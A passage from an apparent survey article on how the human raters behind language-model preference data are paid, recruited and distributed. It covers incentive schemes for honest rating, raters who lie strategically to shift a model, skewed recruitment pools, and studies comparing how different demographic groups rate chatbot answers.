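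Zhang and colleagues show the problem with the peer truth serum, a method from *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings and colleagues, 2017). Raters earn money for matching a peer, and earn more when the answer is rare. If people expect 30% of raters to choose x, a match on x pays 1/0.3, or 3.33, and a match on y pays 1/0.7, or 1.43. With the beliefs used above, an honest rater averages 1.20 per question, and a rater who always reports x averages 1.00. But the honest rater gets the top payment on only 13% of questions, compared with 30% for the other rater, so always reporting x is the better strategy if a bonus depends on top payments.

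Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard, stochastically dominant truthfulness. If a rater's peers are honest, answering honestly must make the rater at least as likely to reach any given score as any other strategy would. Honesty is then best for everyone who prefers higher scores, whatever their attitude to risk.

One way to meet the standard is to turn each score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. A rater can only win or lose, so only the chance of winning matters. But luck then hides much of the difference between careful and careless raters.

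For questions with two possible answers, the researchers propose enforced agreement, which preserves more of that difference. The developer decides in advance how often each answer should appear, for example 50 times each in 100 questions. If a rater gives the popular answer 70 times, the developer changes 20 of those answers at random before checking for matches, so the rater gains nothing by overusing the popular answer. A peer must still be more likely to choose x when the rater prefers x than when the rater prefers y. The method also assumes that the 100 questions are statistically alike, which is awkward for a preference dataset in which every pair of responses is different.

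### Raters who want to change the model

These payment rules assume that raters care only about what they earn. Some also care what the model will say, especially about politics or religion, and people who vote on public leaderboards can have similar motives. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who would lie to influence the model even if nobody paid them.

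Their simplest example has two raters and two responses. To make it concrete, suppose the first rater cares only about warmth and the second only about precision. Response a has half a point of each quality, so it gives each rater a benefit of 1/2, for a total of 1. Response b has three-quarters of a point of warmth and no precision, so it gives the first rater 3/4 and the second nothing. If both raters are honest, a method that maximizes total benefit picks a. But if the first rater pretends to dislike precision as much as they like warmth, a appears to give them no benefit, and the method picks b. The lie raises the first rater's benefit from 1/2 to 3/4 and lowers the total from 1 to 3/4.

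The damage can be much greater. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one dishonest rater, however many raters there are, reduces the average benefit from near its maximum to almost zero. The rater claims to care strongly about a feature that nobody actually cares about but that happens to accompany their favorite response. This is a worst case for a method that estimates each rater's values separately and adds them up, so it doesn't show what typical raters could achieve.

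Ordinary pooled reward models have a similar weakness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) traces it to the Borda count, or average win rate. In the earlier three-response example, y had a Borda count of 62.5% and x had 57.5%. If 15% of raters, all of whom prefer x to y and y to z, falsely claim to prefer z to y, the share choosing y over z falls from 80% to 65%. This lowers y's Borda count to 55% and puts x first.

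Preventing all such manipulation can greatly reduce the benefit a method delivers. A method is strategyproof if no rater can ever get a better result by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method can deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable benefit in the worst case.

The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem: if a voting rule can select three or more options and nobody can ever gain by lying, the rule must be a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favorite always wins. Suppose there are ten raters, and one response gives the dictator a benefit of 1 and the other nine almost nothing, while another gives all ten nearly 1. The first response wins because the dictator prefers it, and about nine-tenths of the possible benefit is lost. Letting the rule use chance does not remove the worst case.

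*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship as its main example of a strategyproof rule. The developer draws one rater at random and follows that rater's preferences, which at least spreads power among the raters. Raters gain nothing by lying, because a report matters only if its author is drawn, and an honest report then gets them their favorite option. But the rule never selects a compromise that every rater ranks second.

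Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the worst case by accepting a small incentive to lie and restricting the problem. Their method first estimates how much each rater values each feature, using only that rater's comparisons, and puts a margin of error around each estimate. It then takes the median estimate across raters for each feature. Finally, it chooses the model behavior that looks best under the least favorable values within the margins of error.

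Exaggeration has little effect on a median. If three raters value humor at −1, 2 and 3, the median is 2, and it stays at 2 if the third rater claims 100. The proof requires that the model can adjust each feature independently. The warmth and precision example breaks this condition, because the model can gain warmth only by giving up precision.

Under that condition, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons they make. The method needs a great many comparisons because one part of the bound on lost benefit is proportional to k√(d/n), where k is the number of raters, d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater. If a developer went from 10 raters to 100, each rater would need to make 100 times as many comparisons to keep that part constant.

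The method can also overlook minorities with strong preferences. The proof relies on the median of the raters' values approaching their average, which may not happen in a skewed population. In the Pell Grant example, the information about student aid brings an average gain but a median loss, so a median rule would leave it out no matter how many raters took part. Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that the raters represent the target population, so their method doesn't address sampling bias.

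### Rewarding past accuracy

Hao and Duan consider raters who work for a platform over a long period and want as much influence, or pay, as possible. The platform gives each rater a weight and updates it after every round. A crude updating rule can encourage exaggeration. Suppose raters report the probability that a road is congested, and the truth is recorded as 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. A rater receives a weight of 1 if the report is within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 if it is only within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A rater who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a weight of 0.3 from reporting 0.6 and a weight of 0.6 from reporting 0.8.

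They reduce each rater's weight in proportion to the squared error of the rater's report, so raters do best by reporting the probability they actually believe. They prove that the platform's average loss approaches that of the most accurate rater, with a gap that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of rounds.

After each round, the platform must find out what really happened, which road sensors can record in the case of traffic. Hao and Duan note that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks lack this kind of verification. A value judgment has no fact for a sensor to record. They also aim to give the most accurate rater the largest weight and to shrink the weights of inaccurate raters toward zero, which is a poor fit for a survey of values.

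### Agreement-based pay and a diverse pool

Schemes that pay raters based on each other's answers require the raters to be alike in some respect, but raters who represent a varied public may not be. How serious this conflict is depends on how the raters differ.

Raters can be rewarded for honesty even when they differ in skill. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ask raters to rank several items. Raters gain a point for each pair they order the same way as a peer and lose a point for each pair they order differently. The researchers prove that honesty meets the stochastic dominance standard if all raters see noisy versions of one shared ordering, even if some see it much less clearly than others. This condition lets raters differ in how well they perceive quality, but requires them to value the same things.

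Differences in values are harder to handle, as an earlier payment rule for single comparisons shows. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) proposes paying each rater based on how two peers judged related pairs. Suppose Alice compares *a* with *b*, Bob compares a third response, *c*, with *b*, and Carol compares *c* with *a*. If Alice picks *a*, she gains a point if Bob prefers *c* to *b* and another if Carol prefers *a* to *c*, and she loses a point for each opposite judgment. If she picks *b*, the gains and losses are reversed. This works among people with similar tastes, because someone who prefers *a* to *b* has reason to expect that others will rate *a* highly and *b* poorly.

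Now suppose that some raters rank a first, c second and b last, while everybody else has the opposite ranking. Alice ranks a first. If her group makes up 80% of the pool, honesty earns her 1.2 points on average. At 50%, honesty and lying both earn her nothing. At 20%, she loses 1.2 points by being honest and gains 1.2 by lying. In an evenly balanced sample of a polarized public, nobody would have a financial reason to be honest, and in a lopsided one, the smaller group would earn more by lying. Agreement-based pay would therefore make a recruitment error worse, because the group with too few raters would also have the most reason to hide its views.

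Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of similar raters may fail for political opinions. Milder differences in taste did little harm when they tested the rule on people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Among 249 Japanese women of similar age and regional background, 76.3% would have earned a positive payment for reporting their actual rankings, compared with 78.5% of all 5,000 people in the dataset. The average payment was almost identical, at 0.137 and 0.138 points.

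This is encouraging, but sushi is a much less divisive subject than abortion or immigration. The test was also a simulation that compared the real rankings with random answers, so it doesn't show whether people would lie for money. About a fifth of the 5,000 people would have earned nothing or lost points by being honest. Some were probably unlucky in the random draw of peers, but anyone who consistently lost could have gained as much by reversing every answer.

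Developers could compare each rater's answers with those of similar people. In the same work, Chen and colleagues propose paying people for agreeing with a friend and penalizing them for agreeing with a stranger, assuming that friends tend to think alike. They simulated this with 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm, asking whether each user listened to a given artist. Honest answers earned an average of 0.37 points for Lady Gaga, but only 0.14 for the Beatles.

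Matching by similarity requires the developer to know who resembles whom, and the same problem recurs within each group. Suppose 80% of group A prefer x and 20% prefer y. Output agreement within the group protects the 80% from an opposing majority in the pool, but the 20% would match a peer only 20% of the time if they answered honestly.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion about diversity. It proves that peer prediction can remain truthful when participants have different priors, provided the pool is large and diverse. The result concerns evaluating and training language models, and its participants differ in what they expect before they answer. It doesn't remove the incentive to lie in the example with Alice, where everyone could agree about the size of each group and still want opposite things.

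On contested questions, flat pay may therefore be safer than paying for agreement. It gives raters no reason to read carefully, but it doesn't reward them for hiding a minority view. A developer could encourage careful reading separately by paying for correct answers to factual questions about the two responses, since those questions have known answers.

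## Records of recruitment: who the raters have been

Sampling bias depends on who took part, but most preference datasets include little information about their raters. The fullest records come from projects that surveyed their raters' demographics. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected website visitors' judgments about self-driving cars. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) presents a public chatbot dataset built with the help of volunteers. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes a small team of contractors.

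| Project | People | How they joined | Answered the survey | Main skews among those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | 2.3 million | Chose to visit a website | 586,000 (25%) | 27% women; mostly college-educated and in their 20s and 30s |
| OpenAssistant | Over 13,500 | Volunteered online | 270 (2%) | 89% male; median age 26 |
| InstructGPT | About 40 | Passed a screening test for paid work | 19 (about half) | Three-quarters under 35; 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American |

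All three surveys were optional. The last column therefore describes people who selected themselves twice, first by joining and then by answering.

### The Moral Machine and the vote built on it

The Moral Machine website opened in June 2016. It showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and asked whether the car should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. Each session had 13 dilemmas, and visitors could play as many sessions as they liked. By December 2017 they had made almost 40 million decisions.

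The researchers relied on the site going viral rather than inviting particular people. Visitors could share a summary of their choices on social media, which probably brought in people much like themselves. Rahwan (2018), in *Reporting Summary*, a form filed with the journal *Nature*, calls the sample "self-selected". The demographic survey appeared four months after the launch, so visitors who came only before then never saw it.

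Awad and colleagues suggest that their sample is close to the tech-savvy public likely to buy driverless cars first. That is a fair defense if the target population is early buyers, but a weaker one if it includes pedestrians, who appear in many of the dilemmas and face the risk whether or not they buy such a car. The researchers also warn policymakers not to treat the data as the final word on what society prefers.

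Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, had already used the site's data to build a model that could make the car's choice. They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 voters, or about 14 each. For every voter, they estimated a weight for each feature of an outcome, such as the number of victims or their ages. An outcome's score is the weighted sum of its features, and a voter is more likely to pick the outcome with the higher score. They then averaged the weights across voters, counting each voter equally. In an emergency, the car would choose the outcome with the highest score under the average weights.

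They prove that under this model that outcome would be a winner under many common voting rules, including plurality and the Borda count. The voting rule therefore matters little, but the result still depends on who votes. Suppose that women give some feature a weight of 2 and men give it a weight of 1. The average is 1.3 in a pool that is 70% male and 1.5 in a public that is half male. If a competing consideration has a weight of 1.4, the car makes opposite choices in the two cases. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it takes the voters as given. The researchers describe the outcome as society's choice, with society "represented by the voters whose preferences were elicited".

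*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that the experiment's purpose changed. Edmond Awad had called it purely descriptive, but he and two other team members also helped write the voting proposal. In Coyne's terms, the visitors were first treated as evidence about attitudes and later as an authority, a role for which a self-selected crowd is poorly qualified. The proposal does limit the vote to cases where every technical way of avoiding the crash has failed and the law does not settle what to do.

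The Moral Machine had an enormous number of respondents, but a parallel project on kidney donation, described by Noothigattu and colleagues, had far fewer. In that project, Freedman and colleagues derived "societal" weights for eight types of patient from the answers of 289 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The weights were used only to break ties between plans that matched the same number of patients with donors.

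### OpenAssistant's volunteers

OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote prompts and replies, rated them, and ranked competing replies. The dataset contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. Most messages are in English or Spanish. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the amount of English to the project's origins in the English-speaking open-source community, and the amount of Spanish to publicity from prominent figures in Spanish-language machine learning.

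The team announced its demographic survey in the project's channel on Discord, a chat platform. They acknowledge that this favored people who used Discord and were active at the time. Elsewhere in the paper they describe 89.1% of "the annotators" as male, although about 98% of the volunteers did not answer the survey. If 70% of the volunteers who didn't answer were men, about 70% of all the volunteers would be men. The survey is good evidence that the project attracted many young men, but it can't establish how many.

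The instructions told rankers to put accuracy and helpfulness first and to leave personal beliefs aside, which should have reduced the influence of the volunteers' own views. But the instructions also told them to penalize replies without "adequate warnings", and a 26-year-old programmer and a retired nurse may disagree about what is adequate. Kilcher and colleagues concede that the dataset is bound to reflect its contributors' values and interests.

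The site's rewards probably strengthened that influence. Volunteers earned points toward a public leaderboard, and a reply could earn many more points if other users ranked it highly, so contributors had a reason to write what this community liked. The same community wrote and ranked the replies, whereas in most preference datasets a language model writes the responses.

### Small teams of contractors

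OpenAI hired its InstructGPT raters through Upwork, a freelancing site, and the data vendor Scale AI. It wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, but said it could not legally hire on demographic criteria. Instead, it asked applicants which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech for. This may have helped OpenAI find people who knew about a range of groups, but it did not ensure that members of those groups were included in the right proportions.

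The reward model's training set contained rankings for about 33,000 prompts, or roughly 830 per contractor. OpenAI also hired a second set of raters, who contributed no training data, to see whether the model suited them too. Such a test can reveal quirks of the original team, but it is much less informative about people who would never apply for this kind of work.

The 21 raters who answered a voluntary survey for an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), came from a range of backgrounds but were more likely to be White and American. Of the 19 who answered the InstructGPT survey two years later, about half identified as Southeast Asian and about a third as White. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that the make-up of a company's raters can change substantially from one project to the next.

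Anthropic's raters came mainly from Mechanical Turk. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe inviting US-based workers who held the site's "Master" qualification, then adding freelancers from Upwork. They also tried the general and international workforce. Spot checks convinced them that its data was considerably worse, though they note that they did not study this systematically, so selecting raters for quality also meant selecting them by country.

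The researchers chose which workers to keep by the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, because they expected people who wrote well to judge well too. They didn't filter workers by agreement with staff, and a later check found that researchers and workers agreed only about 63% of the time. This selection method left workers freer to disagree than OpenAI's screening did, but it favored fluent writers, whose tastes in prose may differ from those of most users.

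### How a few raters can dominate

Anthropic reviewed its Mechanical Turk workers and found that roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data. The finished datasets contain about 162,000 comparisons. If 20 people had also supplied 80% of those, they would have made about 6,500 each on average.

*WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI paper on a model that answers questions by browsing the web, reports a similar pattern. The busiest five of the 56 contractors OpenAI hired provided around half of the data, which included both comparisons and demonstrations of the task. OpenAssistant had thousands of contributors, but a small number of heavy users still supplied a significant proportion of the data.

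Headcount is a poor guide to the size of such a pool. A better one is the effective number of raters:

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

where each s is one rater's share of the data. If ten raters contribute equally, each share is 0.1, the squares add up to 0.1, and the effective number is ten. If 20 raters each supply 4% of the data, their squares alone add up to 0.032, so the effective number cannot exceed 31, even if the remaining 20% of the data comes from thousands of people. The same calculation gives WebGPT at most 18 effective raters out of 56.

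A dataset can be much less accurate when a few raters supply most of the comparisons. Suppose a company recruits 1,000 people at random from a public in which 60% prefer blunt answers. If they all contribute equally, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, and the chance that the dataset shows a majority against bluntness is less than one in a billion. If 20 of them supply 80% of the comparisons, the margin of error is about 18 points, and that chance rises to about 13%. These figures assume that each rater applies the same taste to every comparison. Concentration does less harm when raters' choices depend mostly on the particular responses, as they might on questions of fact.

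The busiest raters may also be unusual, or become unusual through the work. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) asks whether repetitive rating changes a person's preferences. Bai and colleagues discouraged repetition, and they suspected that this led workers who had done the task many times to drift toward more esoteric conversations.

Concentration is easier to correct than self-selection, because the data can show how much each rater contributed. A developer that records who made each comparison can count every rater equally, as Noothigattu and colleagues did. Someone who played 50 sessions of the Moral Machine then has no more influence than someone who played one. Awad and colleagues repeated their analysis using only each visitor's first completed session, and found effects of similar size in the same directions. Like other reweighting, counting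 raters equally makes estimates less precise, and people who never joined are still missing.

### After Mechanical Turk

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026, after 21 years. It had stopped accepting new customers in July, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026). Amazon's documentation put the workforce at more than 500,000 people in 190 countries, but The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) notes that this count was not recent.

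Amazon gave no specific reason. Competitors had been taking business for years. In In These Times' *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*, Krista Pawloski, an organizer with the workers' group Turkopticon, names Outlier, Appen, Mercor, Telus and Prolific among them. Doubts had also grown about whether the answers still came from people. The Next Web cites a 2023 study by researchers in Switzerland that found up to 46% of the site's workers were using AI models for their tasks.

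Researchers who used Mechanical Turk could at least cite published statistics about its workforce. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (2024) collected no demographic information from its own raters and instead cited figures showing that 75% of the site's workers were in the US, 16% were in India, and 51% were male. Such figures are a weak substitute for surveying the raters. If about 20 people can produce most of a dataset, averages across half a million workers reveal little about them.

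Demand has moved to firms that sell curated workforces and expert annotation. This should help where raters provide facts, but the effect on values is less clear. Credential requirements narrow the pool of raters. OpenAI needed contractors who could do difficult research tasks for WebGPT, and those contractors usually had at least an undergraduate degree. A doctor hired to check medical answers may also be choosing how cautious the model sounds, and doctors and patients may want different levels of caution.

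Outsiders can seldom tell who the raters are, because companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't disclose their raters' demographics and data vendors have little reason to. Some academic datasets do better, such as PRISM, which includes census-matched samples. In 2023, *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* called for more openness about who produces the data and whether that group is diverse.

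### From a skewed pool to a wrong answer

A recruitment record cannot show that a skew changed any answer. With two groups, the error is the amount by which one group is over-represented multiplied by the difference between the groups' preferences, and the record gives only the first. If OpenAssistant's volunteers really were 89% male, men were over-represented by about 39 percentage points. The error would then be about 20 points on a question where men and women differ by 50 points, but less than 1 point where they differ by 2.

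Bai and colleagues found that their reward model's scores accurately predicted how often their workers would prefer one response to another, but they similarly expect the predictions to hold for other users only if those users "are well-represented by our crowdworker distribution".

The Moral Machine is unusual because its researchers had both the demographics and the answers, so they could test whether the demographic skew affected the results. They divided the US visitors who had filled in the survey into 300 cells by age, gender, income and education. Twenty cells were empty or unusable, but these held less than 4% of the people in a census sample of 15 million. They then reweighted the other 280 cells to match the census. Only the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers changed much. The five strongest preferences changed slightly in size but stayed in the same order.

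This is good evidence that those four traits did not drive the main US results. It doesn't necessarily apply to the other 129 countries in the analysis, or to chatbot responses, where groups may disagree more. Awad and colleagues also note that each way of weighting the worldwide results can be both justified and criticized. Counting every visitor equally favors countries that sent many visitors, counting every country equally gives Luxembourg as much weight as India, and weighting by population gives the most influence to the most populous countries.

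The researchers also call it a strong assumption that visitors resemble nonvisitors with the same four traits. They suggest the site attracted AI and self-driving-car enthusiasts. A census sample does not identify enthusiasts, so the weights could not correct for too many of them.

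## Comparison studies: how far different groups rate differently

A skewed pool of raters distorts the results only if the over-represented people rate differently from everyone else, and that can't be determined from recruitment records. To measure the difference, researchers have to collect judgments from people in different groups and record who gave each one.

### Which chatbot people prefer

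PRISM, the source of the earlier example about South Africa's president, links every rating to a detailed profile of the rater. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. In late 2023, 1,396 of them held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The researchers asked each participant for two conversations about anything, two about something important to the participant, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

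Prolific could match samples to the census only in the UK and the US, and only on age, ethnicity and gender. The researchers set a quota of at least 300 people for each. Elsewhere, they ran 33 separate national studies so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate. The full sample still leans White, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

The participants chose their own questions, which makes group comparisons harder. Women and non-binary people talked about gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and older people talked more about elections and travel. Of the links between a trait and a topic that the researchers tested, 11% were significant at a level where chance would produce about 1%. But people from different backgrounds also asked many of the same things. For example, seven religious and seven nonreligious people wrote near-identical prompts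 asking whether God exists. Differences between people persisted even when the prompt was the same.

The ranking of the 21 models depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Mistral 7B rose seven places among participants from Africa, Llama 7B fell seven in Asia, and Google's PaLM 2 fell four in the US. Some of these shifts are probably due to chance. When the researchers drew random samples of 100 people from the whole pool, the top ten models had fairly similar chances of ranking well. The US and UK quotas accounted for at least 600 of the 1,500 participants, so the other regions averaged fewer than 200 people each.

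Kirk and colleagues then simulated a developer's choice between models. They drew a group of people from the US sample, selected the model with the group's highest average rating, and measured how well other Americans liked it. Random groups of 10 or 20 people were more likely than groups of 100 to choose a model that the public rated lower. Groups of 100 men made worse choices for the public than representative groups of the same size. Groups of 100 White people appeared to make better choices for the population as a whole, which is mostly White, but their choices left non-White participants worse off.

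No model satisfied a majority of raters. The most popular one in the US won 45% of the time against three others chosen at random, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe a much larger study, HUMAINE, in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. All three work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in carefully recruited samples. They recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK, with quotas for 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Participants chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models at once, for at least three turns, then picked a winner or declared a tie. The study covered 28 models.

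The researchers extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow for ties and for differences between groups. Each chatbot gets a baseline score, plus adjustments for the rater's age group, ethnicity and politics. To estimate the score for the whole population, they average the adjustments using census shares as weights. Suppose a chatbot's age adjustment is +0.3 among the youngest adults, 0 in the middle group and −0.3 among the oldest, and these groups make up 30%, 30% and 40% of the population. Its average age adjustment is then −0.03.

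Age divided people most. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and among older people in both countries, so a company that asked only young Americans would have picked a different winner.

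Ranks can make a small disagreement look large, because many of the lower-ranked chatbots were statistically indistinguishable. If the win rates of 28 chatbots were evenly spaced from 35% to 65%, adjacent chatbots would be 1.1 percentage points apart, and a chatbot could move 2.8 places by gaining or losing about 3 points. HUMAINE also left out gender and education. Its census weights correct the mix of ages, ethnicities and political affiliations, but all its participants were people who do paid studies on Prolific.

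### What people consider unsafe

Safety ratings allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can have everyone rate the same conversations. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 people in the US to judge 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each rater answered 16 questions about topics such as harmful content, bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" counted as an unsafe rating. The recruiters aimed for equal numbers across four racial or ethnic groups and three age groups. The researchers later removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label.

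Of the racial groups among the remaining 104 raters, Latine raters agreed with one another most on a reliability measure, while White raters had the largest majorities. Both can be true because reliability measures discount agreement expected by chance. A group that rates almost everything safe will have large majorities but may still score low on reliability. Neither measure shows how far one group's ratings differ from another's.

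The data include too few people to measure that gap precisely on a single conversation. The four largest racial groups had 21 to 25 raters each, which gives a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Effects for combinations of traits are even harder to measure. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), a companion analysis, estimated these effects. For one small combination that included Indigenous raters, it put the probability that the effect ran in the estimated direction at 54%, which is close to chance.

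The crowd's majority verdict also differed from the label given by the company's in-house safety experts on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% the expert said safe and the crowd said unsafe. A majority vote can hide considerable concern, since a conversation that 45 of the 104 raters flagged as unsafe would still count as safe.

*PluriHarms* (2026), a newer dataset, contains harmfulness ratings from 100 people on 150 prompts, including some chosen to divide opinion. Raters' education and experience of toxic content helped explain who disagreed with whom, but their effects depended partly on the prompt's topic. A group's average strictness can therefore be a poor guide to its views on a particular kind of harm.

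### Differences within and between countries

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), by researchers mostly at Meta, compared countries directly. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 adults each from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips or a funny wedding toast, and chose among four answers to each. One was a language model's default answer. For most prompts, the other three lay at different points on one of two scales, either from traditional to secular values or from an emphasis on security to one on self-expression.

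People in the same country varied widely, but the five countries looked much alike. This was unexpected because the two scales come from the World Values Survey, where they account for large differences between countries. That survey asks about subjects such as God, abortion and national pride. The researchers suggest that the countries looked alike in their study because the prompts were ordinary and nonpolitical.

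The spread within countries is partly noise. If the prompts divided evenly between the scales, each person made only about seven choices on each. Random choices alone would then produce scores with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity between countries is more reliable because each national average covers thousands of people.

Zhang and colleagues also found that raters may seldom be able to show how their values differ. They had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models leaned toward secular and self-expression values, and their answers matched the preferences of only 41% of people. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt, usually none of them expressed traditional values. Suppose someone tells a chatbot about a bereavement, and all four answers offer secular comfort. A religious rater and a secular rater may then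 choose the same answer, and the dataset will show them agreeing even though their values differ.

Studies that compare ordinary chatbot answers, as PRISM does, may therefore understate group differences. Zhang and colleagues propose asking one model for four answers that represent diverse values, which raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset separate from the survey, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion splits on a single question.

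### How well background predicts a rating

Other research suggests that a rater's background matters little. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) examined ten datasets in which people had labelled texts on subjective questions. The raters' background explained between 1.4% and 10.6% of the variance in their labels, while differences between the texts explained up to 70%. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) studied tweets that people had judged for sexism. It attributed 92% of the variance to differences between tweets and the other 8% to demographics and unexplained error combined.

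These percentages depend heavily on the choice of texts. If a dataset contains many tweets that everybody calls sexist and many that nobody does, most of the variance will lie between tweets, even if groups disagree sharply about the rest. A low figure for demographics is therefore good evidence that groups agree on most items in that dataset, but weaker evidence that they agree on the contested ones.

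*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) cites earlier findings that differences between individual raters often exceed those between demographic groups. Inferring a person's view from their group's average is called the ecological fallacy. If 60% of older raters prefer formal answers, assuming that any given older rater does will be wrong 40% of the time. A company makes a similar mistake if it hires one person from each group and treats that person's answers as the group's.

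*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether knowing raters' backgrounds helps to predict their individual ratings. The data came from 5,002 Americans, who made 111,780 judgments of whether online comments were toxic. The basic model learned from each rater's own past labels. The researchers then added a component shared by raters of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation, and compared this with a version that assigned raters to groups at random. Using the real groups did not significantly improve predictions. For men, the model scored 68.0 out of 100 without group information, 67.7 with the real groups and 67.6 with random groups.

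This was a demanding test of whether group membership improves predictions, because the basic model had already learned from an average of roughly 17 labels per rater, and those labels partly reflect the rater's background. The test also used one trait at a time and a broad definition of toxicity. The result shows that group membership adds little once a model has learned from someone's past ratings, but it doesn't show how far the groups' averages differ.

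Even a person's own history has helped little in predicting their choices between chatbot answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalyzed PRISM and found that people differed consistently in some tastes, especially in how long they liked answers to be. But personal information improved the prediction of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's pooled choices improved it by 1.11. The median participant had six conversations, too few to estimate individual tastes well. *PRISM-X* (2026) brought back 530 of the participants two years later and found that training on one person's preferences was only marginally better than training on everyone's pooled preferences.

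Some of the variation that raters' backgrounds don't explain may not reflect lasting differences between people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that some PRISM raters scored an identical answer at least 15 points apart on different occasions.

### Why a small share of the variance can still matter

Groups can differ little on average even when individuals disagree a lot, and these small average differences can still reverse a ranking. As in the earlier example, suppose groups A and B are the same size, 55% of the population prefers response x to response y, and the skewed pool has four members of B for every member of A.

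| Group A preferring x | Group B preferring x | Variance in individual choices explained by group | Pool preferring x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57.5% | 52.5% | 0.3% | 53.5% |
| 60% | 50% | 1% | 52% |
| 65% | 45% | 4% | 49% |
| 80% | 30% | 25% | 40% |

In the third row, group membership explains only 4% of the variance, yet the pool ranks the two responses in the wrong order. The share of variance is small because it is roughly the square of the gap between the groups when opinion is split fairly evenly between two options and the groups are of equal size. A gap of 20 points (0.2) therefore gives a share of about 0.04. The error in the pool's average, however, is proportional to the gap itself.

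By this rule, the range of 1.4% to 10.6% would correspond to gaps of about 12 to 33 percentage points. This is only a rough guide, because the ten datasets covered many texts and the analysis combined several traits. If one group's share of the pool is off by 30 points, gaps of that size would produce errors of about 4 to 10 points. Such errors can change the majority answer to a close question, and training with a weak drift penalty would then enlarge them, but they matter little when 80% of people agree.

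The second row of the table shows why background can also be useless for predicting individual choices. Without knowing anyone's group, the best guess is that each person prefers x, which is right 55% of the time. Knowing the groups doesn't improve this. The best guess for A is still x, which is right 60% of the time, and any guess for B is right half the time, so the average remains 55%. A test of predictive accuracy would therefore miss the 10-point difference between the groups.

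Averaging over a large pool of raters tends to cancel out individual differences, but it does not correct for groups that are over- or underrepresented. A developer estimating public opinion therefore has to consider group averages as well as individual variation, while one personalizing a chatbot has reason to focus mostly on individual variation.

### Whether one crowd's values predict another's choices

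OpenAI has asked people what a good answer should contain, as well as which answer they prefer. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the US. The participants, who could all read English, ranked four possible answers to each of up to 20 prompts on value-laden subjects and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of an AI model told to apply the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave.

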